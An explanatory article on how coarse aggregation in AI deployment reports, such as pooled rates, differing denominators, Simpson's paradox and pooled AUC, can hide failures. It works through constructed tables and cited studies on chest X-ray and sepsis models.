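# What coarse aggregation in AI deployment reporting hides

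## What a deployment report counts and what its averages leave out

A deployment report is a published or filed account of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs or fails after its release, or of how people use it. Unlike the test results that developers publish beforehand, it draws its cases from real hospitals, roads and conversations.

There is little agreement on what such a report should contain. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and participants' remarks from three workshops, and found that practitioners lacked trusted standards for monitoring. One participant complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The people who write a report therefore choose, within legal requirements, which events to count and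 how finely to split the count. If they report one average for many places or kinds of user, it can look healthy while the system fails badly for one of them.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named companies, including carmakers and robotaxi operators, to report certain crashes. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* applies when an automated driving system, or a system that steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision, was running within 30 seconds of such a crash. NHTSA uses the reports to look for safety defects. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used them to compare highly automated vehicles with human drivers, and in 2026 it asked NHTSA to require companies to report their mileage in a standard form.

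Online platforms publish reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act, using a template the European Commission set in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). The template covers the accuracy of automated content moderation. The regulation requires reports every six months from the largest platforms and yearly from most others. AI companies also publish figures on their own chatbots. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of a mental health emergency.

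In medicine, a hospital or a vendor can report on a predictive model through an external validation study. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a test on patients from a different place, period or setting from those in the training data. The study is a deployment report if the model is already in use where it is tested, and its likely readers are the doctors and managers who must decide whether to keep the model. Members of the public could also contribute through a mechanism proposed in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which would let anyone report a problem they run into with a deployed system. Evaluators could then pool the reports over time and look for fine-grained failures.

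### Units, cells and denominators

A reporting unit is a category for which a report gives a separate figure, such as a hospital, a city or a language. The European template requires the largest platforms to state the accuracy of automated moderation for each official language, so each language is a reporting unit. A pooled figure is one number computed over several units, such as a platform's accuracy across all languages.

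Disaggregation means reporting a separate figure for each unit. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this "disaggregated evaluation" when the units are groups of people, and compare it to the US rule that clinical trials must report results separately by race, gender and age. A cell is narrower than a unit and holds only the cases that share a value on two or more units, such as Spanish speakers at one hospital.

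The categories in a report sometimes overlap. Under the European template, a moderator who speaks German, French and English counts in the figure for each language but only once in the total, so the language figures can add up to more moderators than the platform has.

A report's denominator is the total by which it divides its failures, such as uses, users, miles or alerts. The same failures produce different rates under different denominators. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* (2025), for example, reports one year's road injuries as 75 people per 100 million vehicle miles, 729 per 100,000 residents, 799 per 100,000 registered vehicles and 1,028 per 100,000 licensed drivers. Someone weighing the risk of a journey needs the rate per mile, but planning hospital beds requires the rate per resident.

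Companies that report automated-vehicle crashes to NHTSA do not have to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so a company with more crashes may simply drive more. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically may also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, and two companies may report the same crash. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such counts are useful for spotting incidents but are not enough to rank systems, because they reflect both a system's behaviour and the scale and difficulty of its deployment.

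### Measures for systems that flag cases

Many deployed systems make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to refer a patient or remove a post. Reports on these systems rely on a few measures, each with its own denominator. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. It flags 150 patients, 80 of whom have the disease.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of flagged cases that rightly got a flag | 80 of 150, or 53% |
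| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of cases needing a flag that got one | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of cases needing no flag that got one anyway | 70 of 900, or 7.8% |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | Probability that the system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one | 0.9 means that the sick patient gets the higher score in 90% of sick–healthy pairs |

AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate it with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX ranked well, with an AUC of 0.91. If a programming error divided every probability by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but every woman would fall below the 10% threshold that doctors often use for advanced surgery.

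Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, but a test for a rare condition can have a low false positive rate and very low precision. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, 100 people are sick. A test that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy produces 9,999 false positives, so its precision is just under 1%. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, the same test would have a precision of 99%. Precision therefore varies with case mix, the proportions of easy and hard cases, or of different groups, within a unit. When a platform or hospital group pools its precision, it averages over differences in case mix as well as in the quality of the system.

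### The pooled rate as a weighted average

If unit *i* has a share *wᵢ* of all uses, and the system fails there at rate *rᵢ*, then

pooled rate = *w₁r₁* + *w₂r₂* + … + *wₖrₖ*

provided that the *k* units do not overlap and together cover every use. The shares add up to 1. When one unit's rate rises by a percentage point and nothing else changes, the pooled rate rises by that unit's share of a point: half a point for a hospital with half the uses, a fiftieth of a point for a clinic with 2% of them. A unit's influence on the pooled rate is its share of the denominator, and the severity of its failures does not enter into it.

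Suppose an AI tool that answers patients' questions is used 50,000 times at hospital A, 30,000 times at hospital B and 20,000 times at hospital C. At each hospital, 10% of uses are in Spanish and the rest are in English. The tool fails in 2% of uses in each language at each hospital, except in Spanish at hospital C, where it fails in 20%.

| Failures | English | Spanish | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
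| Hospital A | 900 of 45,000 (2%) | 100 of 5,000 (2%) | 1,000 of 50,000 (2%) |
| Hospital B | 540 of 27,000 (2%) | 60 of 3,000 (2%) | 600 of 30,000 (2%) |
| Hospital C | 360 of 18,000 (2%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 760 of 20,000 (3.8%) |
| All hospitals | 1,800 of 90,000 (2%) | 560 of 10,000 (5.6%) | 2,360 of 100,000 (2.36%) |

The formula gives a pooled rate of 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 3.8% = 2.36%, which few readers would find unusual.

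A report by hospital would show C at 3.8%, nearly double the others, and a manager might look for a problem across the whole site, although English speakers there fare as well as they do elsewhere. A report by language would show Spanish at 5.6%, and the developer might conclude that the tool is poor at Spanish and retrain it, although Spanish speakers at A and B have no more trouble than English speakers. Both reports reflect the fault, but either could lead to the wrong repair. Only a report broken down by hospital and language together would show the 20% rate for Spanish speakers at C.

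Even the cell shows where the problem is without explaining it. C may have a faulty Spanish template, or its Spanish-speaking patients may ask harder questions. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues warn that uncritical use of subgroup figures can mislead, and advise evaluators to state their causal assumptions and control for differences between the groups.

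Filling in the table also requires somebody to check all 100,000 answers. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that conversations with a deployed system already exist but still have to be reviewed and graded, and that grading all of them becomes impractical as systems and versions multiply. A random sample of 1,000 uses from the three hospitals would contain about 20 from the bad cell, with about four failures among them.

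### The same failures over other denominators

Suppose that 20,000 patients made those 100,000 uses, five each, and that the report gives the share of patients who met at least one failure. The 2,360 failures could all have fallen on 472 patients, for whom the tool failed every time, or on 2,360 different patients. The pooled figure could therefore be anywhere from 2.4% to 11.8% of patients, with the same failure rate per use. If failures occur at random, about 67% of the 400 Spanish-speaking patients at C meet at least one (1 − 0.8⁵), against about 10% of everyone else (1 − 0.98⁵). Counting by patient then makes the tool look worse for both groups, and it shows that only about a third of C's Spanish speakers avoid a failure.

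OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The first figure is seven times the second, but both can be right because one counts users and the other counts messages. OpenAI's figures on suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, can't be compared in the same way because their definitions also differ. The user figure covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

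A report can also use failures as the denominator, as when it breaks down incidents by site. In the constructed example, 42% of the 2,360 failures occur at A, 25% at B and 32% at C. A reader with only those percentages would send inspectors to A, which has the most failures only because it has the most patients. Spanish at C accounts for 17% of failures, which is alarming only when compared with its 2% share of uses.

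### How a pooled figure hides a failure

The three-hospital example is a case of dilution, in which a bad unit is too small to move the average much. Barocas and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a test set has 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B. The system is right on every case from A and wrong on every case from B, so its pooled accuracy is 90% even though its accuracy for group B is zero. Dilution also limits how far a bad unit can raise the pooled rate. If the tool at hospital C failed in every Spanish use, the pooled rate would still reach only 3.96%, which would not trigger an alarm set at 5%.

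Cancellation occurs when errors in opposite directions offset each other, which can happen even when every unit is large. It is a particular danger with measures that compare totals, such as the ratio of observed to expected events in Van Calster and colleagues' guidance. The expected number is the sum of the model's estimated probabilities, and a ratio of 1 is ideal. Suppose a model predicts 100 cases of a disease at each of two hospitals, but one hospital sees 50 cases and the other sees 150. The pooled ratio is 200 to 200, or 1, even though the model predicted double the true number at one hospital and a third too few at the other.

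Changes in failure rates can cancel in that way, although the rates themselves cannot, since no unit has fewer than zero failures. If an update to the constructed tool cut A's failure rate from 2% to 1% and raised C's from 3.8% to 6.3%, A would have 500 fewer failures and C 500 more. The pooled rate would stay at 2.36%, so a report that tracked only that rate would show no change for the quarter.

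Gains in one part of the data can also outweigh losses in a much larger part. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to read chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the whole fifth collection, models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on the new data, with a correlation of 0.86. But the researchers found a subset of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the collection, on which the correlation was −0.60. A hospital that picked the model with the best record elsewhere would tend to get a worse one for those images. MIT EECS's summary of the work, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes how a model can learn to associate a disease with an irrelevant marking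 on one hospital's X-rays and miss the disease at a hospital that does not use the marking.

The 55,000 images came from a benchmark, not a live deployment, and the researchers selected them because they broke the pattern, so the result does not mean that three-quarters of patients at a typical hospital are badly served. The result is still more than an artefact of the search. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one, and the researchers checked the selection on models they had not used to make it.

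A pooled comparison of two systems can also mislead through Simpson's paradox, in which one system does better in every subgroup but worse overall.

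## Checking whether a pooled comparison reverses

Suppose an insurer uses two AI systems to process claims. Each handles 10,000 claims, but system X gets mostly routine ones and system Y gets mostly complex ones.

| Errors | Routine | Complex | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) |
| System Y | 10 of 2,000 (0.5%) | 640 of 8,000 (8%) | 650 of 10,000 (6.5%) |

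Y has a lower error rate than X on both routine and complex claims, yet its pooled rate is more than three times X's. An insurer that relied on the pooled rates would keep X, the worse system.

Each pooled rate is a weighted average, and the two systems have different weights. X's rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, close to its routine rate. Y's is 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.8 × 8%, close to its complex rate. Y looks worse because it receives a higher proportion of complex claims, which are much harder for both systems.

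The reversal requires that one kind of case be harder and that the systems handle different shares of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes two situations in which no reversal can occur. The first is when both systems have the same case mix. The second is when one system's worst subgroup rate is better than the other's best. The pooled rates cannot reverse then, because a weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the rates that go into it. Neither situation applies here, since the case mixes differ and Y's 8% on complex claims is worse than X's 1% on routine ones. A smaller difference in mix than the table's would also be enough for a reversal. If 80% of Y's claims were routine, its pooled rate would be 2.0%, still slightly worse than X's.

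The encyclopedia cites simulations in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal. But organisations do not assign work at random. An insurer that trusts Y more will send it the difficult claims, the arrangement most likely to make Y look bad.

Simpson's paradox takes its name from a 1951 paper by the British statistician Edward Simpson. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described similar effects around 1900, and it was not called a paradox until 1972, as Pearl recounts in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013). The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in 1973. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell showed in 1975 that women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier,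 2025) reprints the figures for six departments. Together they admitted 44.5% of men and 30.4% of women, but four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. The reversal is incomplete because the other two admitted men at a higher rate.

### Giving both systems the same case mix

Standardisation removes the difference in mix by recomputing each system's rate with one set of weights. If *mᵢ* is the share of cases of kind *i* in a chosen reference mix, and *rᵢ* is the system's error rate on that kind, then

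standardised rate = *m₁r₁* + *m₂r₂* + … + *mₖrₖ*

This is the formula for the pooled rate, except that the weights no longer come from the system's own workload. With equal shares of routine and complex claims, X's standardised rate is 5.5% and Y's is 4.25%. Other reference mixes give other rates:

| Reference mix (routine to complex) | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10, as in X's claims | 1.9% | 1.25% |
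| 55 to 45, as in all 20,000 claims | 5.05% | 3.875% |
| 50 to 50 | 5.5% | 4.25% |
| 20 to 80, as in Y's claims | 8.2% | 6.5% |

Y leads in every row and would lead under any mix, because it is better on both kinds of claim. Its lead varies with the mix, from 0.65 to 1.7 points, so a report that gives a standardised rate has to state the reference mix. The most useful choice is usually the mix that the winning system will face.

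The same calculation works for Berkeley. If men and women had applied to Charpentier's six departments in the same proportions, and each department had kept its admission rates, about 39% of men and 43% of women would have got in. Death rates need a similar adjustment for age, because older populations have more deaths. In Charpentier's example, Sweden had a higher overall death rate than Costa Rica (9.29 per 1,000 against 8.12) but a lower rate in every age group.

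Standardised rates are hypothetical, however. X processed only 1,000 complex claims, and its standardised rate assumes that its 10% error rate on those would hold for 5,000. If the insurer sends Y the hardest of the complex claims, the two systems' error rates on complex claims are not comparable, and standardising removes only part of Y's disadvantage. Some decisions also still require the pooled figures. A manager who has to staff a team to correct Y's mistakes, for example, needs to know that there were 650 of them.

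### Splitting the gap into mix and rate

Y's pooled rate is 4.6 points above X's. A report can state how much of that gap comes from the claims and how much from the systems. Let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be the shares of kind *i* among X's and Y's claims, and let *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* be X's and Y's error rates on that kind. Then

mix effect = sum over all kinds of (*bᵢ* − *aᵢ*) × (*pᵢ* + *qᵢ*) / 2

rate effect = sum over all kinds of (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) × (*aᵢ* + *bᵢ*) / 2

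and the two effects add up exactly to the gap.

| Percentage points | Routine | Complex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix effect | −0.7 × 0.75 = −0.525 | 0.7 × 9 = +6.3 | +5.775 |
| Rate effect | −0.5 × 0.55 = −0.275 | −2 × 0.45 = −0.9 | −1.175 |
| Gap | | | +4.6 |

Y's harder workload raises its rate by nearly 5.8 points relative to X's, and its better performance lowers it by about 1.2. The mix effect is meaningful mainly as a total, not by claim type, because a smaller share of routine claims is the same thing as a larger share of complex ones.

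The formula uses averages by convention. Valuing the change in mix at X's error rates would give a mix effect of +6.3 and a rate effect of −1.7, while using Y's error rates would give +5.25 and −0.65. The formula above gives the midpoints. The choice does not matter much here because Y performs better and has the harder mix of tasks under all three versions. When the sign of the rate effect depends on the version, each system does better in some subgroups, and no single number can show which is better overall.

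### When growth in easy cases hides a decline

The two "systems" in a comparison may be the same system in two periods. Suppose a customer service assistant handles equal numbers of simple and difficult questions in one quarter, and the company then puts it on a popular web page where people mostly ask simple ones.

| Errors | Simple | Difficult | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 800 of 10,000 (8%) | 900 of 20,000 (4.5%) |
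| Second quarter | 480 of 40,000 (1.2%) | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 1,480 of 50,000 (2.96%) |

The assistant got worse at both kinds of question, yet the company could truthfully report that its error rate had fallen by a third. With the first quarter's mix of questions, the second-quarter rate would have been 5.6%. The change in mix lowered the pooled rate by 2.37 percentage points, while the decline in performance raised it by 0.83.

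An overall rate can also get worse while performance on hard cases improves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes baseball batters who struck out more often over the years even as they improved against difficult pitches, because pitchers threw more of those pitches. A change in the mix of cases may also be deliberate. Charpentier points out that a hospital can climb a ranking by admitting less serious cases. A vendor whose contract caps its error rate has a similar reason to look for easy work.

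Holding the mix fixed works only if the categories keep their meaning. Suppose a system makes 80 errors on 8,000 routine cases (1%) and 200 on 2,000 complex ones (10%). The operator then relabels 1,000 borderline routine cases, which contain 40 of the errors, as complex. The routine rate falls to 0.6% and the complex rate to 8%, although the system has made the same 280 errors. In this case the pooled rate correctly stays at 2.8%, while the drop in both subgroup rates misleadingly looks like an improvement.

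A similar reversal happened in the other direction with the SAT, an American college admission test. The average verbal score rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, but it fell within every band of school grades. The encyclopedia attributes this to grade inflation, which moved the best students in each band into the next one up and lowered the average of the band they left.

### A pooled AUC that no hospital could match

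AUC needs separate treatment because a pooled AUC is not a weighted average of the AUCs at each site. Pooling data from two hospitals adds pairs in which the sick patient comes from one hospital and the healthy patient from the other. If those pairs are easy to rank, the pooled AUC can be higher than the AUC at either hospital.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is an early demonstration. The researchers gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each version on patients it had not seen. They did not train any of the pneumonia models on the Indiana images, so those served as an outside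 test.

| AUC by training data | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at NIH | Tested on both pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sites scored 0.931 on the pooled test, 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Compared with the model trained at Mount Sinai alone, it gained 0.069 on the pooled test but only 0.003 at Mount Sinai and 0.016 at NIH.

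The cause was a difference in prevalence. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from NIH. If prevalence was similar in the test images, then in roughly 73% of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of those pairs right. It ties on the 25% of pairs from the same hospital, which count as half right, so it reaches an AUC of about 0.86 using only the patient's hospital. When the researchers tried such a rule, it scored 0.861.

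A neural network can apply the same rule if it can tell where an X-ray was taken. The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Identifying the hospital doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai, because all of that doctor's patients are at the same hospital.

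For each test set, the researchers chose the cutoff that would catch 95% of pneumonia cases. At those cutoffs, the model trained on data from both hospitals wrongly flagged 29% of healthy patients in the pooled set, but 55% at Mount Sinai and 77% at NIH.

To test their explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was always 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. When both hospitals had a prevalence of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Putting the sick patients at NIH instead had a similar effect, with scores of 0.849 and 0.683. The imbalance raised the pooled score but probably made the model worse at any hospital outside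 the training set.

The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Mount Sinai's high prevalence was partly due to labelling, because the researchers' software counted a case as positive even when a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The network dates from 2018, so its scores don't show how well current models perform, but the arithmetic of pairs applies to any model that can distinguish between its sites.

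Nothing reverses in this example, so it is not Simpson's paradox in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "amalgamation paradox" for the wider family of cases in which an association is stronger in the pooled data than in any subgroup. A reader can check for this by asking for the AUC at each site. Even site-level AUCs may be too coarse, because a network could also tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency ones, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Mount Sinai's own AUC of 0.805 may therefore be partly inflated in the same way.

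### Reversals in groups that have no label

An analyst can only split data by categories that someone has recorded, such as hospital. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, Salaudeen and colleagues searched for reversals without any such categories. Their method, OODSelect, starts from a table showing which of many models classified each image correctly. It gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to minimize the correlation, across models, between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the selected images. A penalty keeps the selection at a chosen size, so the researchers could see how large it could grow before the negative correlation disappeared.

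The size of the subset on which the comparison reversed varied widely between datasets. In tissue images from one hospital, the researchers found 60,000 of 146,722 on which models that were better at spotting tumours in data like their training data tended to be worse. In a collection of online comments, which the models sorted into toxic and harmless, the subset was 25,000 of 52,823. In a set of sketches of everyday objects, it was only 250 of 3,929, and the researchers note that some datasets may have no such subset.

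Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That is possible, but the subset sizes don't establish it. A subset counted if it had a correlation of −0.3 or lower, which means that better models tended to do somewhat worse on it, but not necessarily that the best model did worst.

The share of patients with no abnormality was almost the same in the selected X-rays as in the full collection (39% against 38%), so checking that part of the case mix would have found almost no difference. But models that did better overall did worse on patients with disorders of the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged heart or central chest. A hospital can record those conditions and report results for them separately. It is less likely to be able to run OODSelect, which needs hundreds of models to produce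 stable correlations. The tissue images required 610 models, and one set of photographs required 1,010.

### When the subgroups disagree

Y beats X on every kind of claim, so Y wins under any reference mix. In other comparisons, one subgroup often gains while another loses, and whether the pooled figure rises or falls then depends on the mix.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small language models to avoid gender bias and then measured whether other biases changed. They used a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Half the questions are ambiguous, which means that they do not contain enough information to pick out one person, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half supply the missing information. Pooled accuracy rose for every model on every kind of bias they measured. For questions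 about physical appearance, the two halves moved in opposite directions:

| Accuracy before and after training | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.7% |

After training, the models more often chose a person when they had no grounds to choose anyone, the kind of stereotyping the ambiguous questions are meant to detect.

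Paraschou and colleagues relate the result to Simpson's paradox, but it is a case of cancellation. The mix of questions was half and half both before and after training, and accuracy on clear questions did improve. Authors use the term differently. Teng and Lin (2026), in *De-paradox Tree*, count it as one form of Simpson's paradox when subgroups respond differently and some contradict the overall trend. The distinction matters because standardisation corrects for an unequal mix but cannot resolve a genuine conflict between subgroups.

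It can show how much the conclusion depends on the benchmark's even split between ambiguous and unambiguous questions. If more than about 59% of questions were ambiguous, Llama's pooled accuracy on physical appearance would have fallen. The threshold is about 70% for Mistral and 78% for Qwen. The share of ambiguous questions from real users may well be above these thresholds or far below them, and a company that deploys such a model should find out before it reports an improvement.

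### When the pooled figure is the one to trust

Finer figures can also be misleading. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns 2,000 patients to one of two AI tools that warn staff when a patient is getting worse. It then reports deaths separately for patients who stayed on the ward and those who went to intensive care.

| Deaths | Stayed on the ward | Went to intensive care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
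| Old tool | 14 of 700 (2%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) |
| New tool | 27 of 900 (3%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 57 of 1,000 (5.7%) |

With the new tool, the death rate is higher both on the ward and in intensive care, but 17 fewer patients died. Its earlier warnings let ward staff treat about 200 patients who would otherwise have gone to intensive care. Those patients were sicker than most people on the ward, so they raised the death rate there. Intensive care was left with only the most serious cases, so its death rate rose too. Standardising to an equal mix of ward and intensive care patients would give death rates of 11% for the old tool and 16.5% for the new one, and the hospital would drop the tool that was saving lives.

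The insurance example differs because a claim is routine or complex before any system touches it, whereas the warning tool helps decide who goes to intensive care. Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causation, illustrates this causal difference with a drug. In Pearl's table, 50% of patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 40% of those who did not take it, but the drug's recovery rate was 10 points lower among men and 10 points lower among women. A drug cannot change a patient's sex, and more men than women took it, so the separate figures are right and the drug is harmful. If the two groups were instead patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, and the drug worked partly by changing blood pressure, the pooled figures would be right and the drug would be helpful. The data are identical in both cases, so no statistical test can tell them apart, and the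 analyst has to know how the data came about.

Pearl's rule for choosing, the back-door criterion, has two conditions. The system being judged must not affect the splitting variable, and splitting must remove the influence of any confounder, meaning anything else that affects both which system a case gets and how the case turns out. If both hold, the analyst should split the data and standardise to the mix of the whole population. If the system affects the splitting variable, and nothing else makes the two sets of cases different, the pooled comparison is the right one. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) likewise recommends accepting the overall figure when the splitting variable is a step between cause and effect, and reweighting to a common mix when it is a confounder.

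Pearl also proves a theorem that explains why reversals seem so strange. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, as long as the action does not change the subgroups' relative sizes. Moving all of X's claims to Y would not make any claim more complex, so if the subgroup rates hold, the insurer's total errors must fall. The theorem does not apply to the warning tool, because the tool changes how many patients are in each group.

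Whether to use the pooled or the separate figures sometimes depends on the question. At Berkeley, an applicant's sex may have influenced which department they applied to, which would make department a step between sex and admission. By the rule above, someone asking how sex affected the chance of admission by any route should use the pooled figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that discrimination is a narrower question, about whether a department treated male and female applicants differently, and needs the separate figures. Similar confounding affects comparisons of a model's accuracy between groups of people, and comparisons of crash rates, such as Tesla's, between different kinds of road.

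Asking which came first is a good test, but it can fail. Suppose that wealthy patients and patients with a hidden illness are both more likely to have had an earlier scan. Wealth also influences which AI system a patient's hospital can afford, and the illness makes new scans harder to read. Among patients with an earlier scan, those who aren't wealthy are more likely to be ill, because wealth is less likely to explain why they were scanned. Comparing the systems only among patients with an earlier scan would therefore give the cheaper system harder cases, even if the two systems faced equally hard cases overall. It would be wrong to split by earlier scan here, even though that scan came before either system was involved.

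Splitting the data by more variables does not guarantee a better answer. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again when the students are grouped by both age and parents' income. The pooled and split figures can also both be wrong because a confounder is missing from the data. If the stakes justify it, assigning cases to systems at random avoids the problem, since both systems then get the same mix of cases, apart from chance.

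### A short checking procedure

Software can search a large dataset for reversals, but many of those it finds will be redundant. If each hospital runs its own version of a tool, for example, a reversal by hospital will appear again as a reversal by version. In *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025) found that between 20.3% and 47.8% of reversals in the real datasets they examined were redundant. To compare two systems or two periods, it is usually better to start with a few variables known to make cases harder.

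1. For each variable, write out the number of cases and failures in every subgroup, for both systems, next to the pooled rates. For AUC, get the figure at each site, along with the prevalence there.
2. Compare the case mixes. If they are the same, the pooled comparison cannot reverse, although it can still hide a subgroup that has got worse.
3. Ask whether the system could have changed which subgroup a case fell into, or whether anyone has redefined the subgroups. If so, do not standardise by that variable.
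4. Otherwise, standardise both systems to the mix expected in use, and then to each system's own mix. If the winner changes, report the subgroups and do not name an overall winner.
5. Publish the mix effect and the rate effect alongside the gap.
6. Check whether the subgroup differences could be due to chance. Even with 20,000 claims, Y's two-point lead on complex ones has a 95% confidence interval that runs from just above zero to about four points, because X handled only 1,000 of them.

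## Reporting by institution

A vendor that sells an AI tool to hundreds of organisations often publishes one performance figure for it, and each buyer has to guess whether that figure will hold at its own site. Researchers have closely tested whether it does for a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage the organs and kill. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets.

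### One sepsis model at many hospitals

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Researchers at the University of Michigan got 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 of their own hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. At a threshold of 6, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), and only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, a precision of 12%. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its recall was 33%. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

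Epic's figure differs from Michigan's partly because the two counted different cases as sepsis. Malcom explains in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from the doctor's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies, and removed scores for patients whom doctors were already treating when the alert came. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

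A definition cannot explain differences between hospitals that all use the same one. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's performance at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, later obtained the figures for each hospital:

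| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

The average over the nine hospitals is 0.65. The model did worst at A and B, where it ranked patients barely better than chance. Those two hospitals had about 59% of all the sepsis cases, so an average that counts each hospital once overstates how well the model performed.

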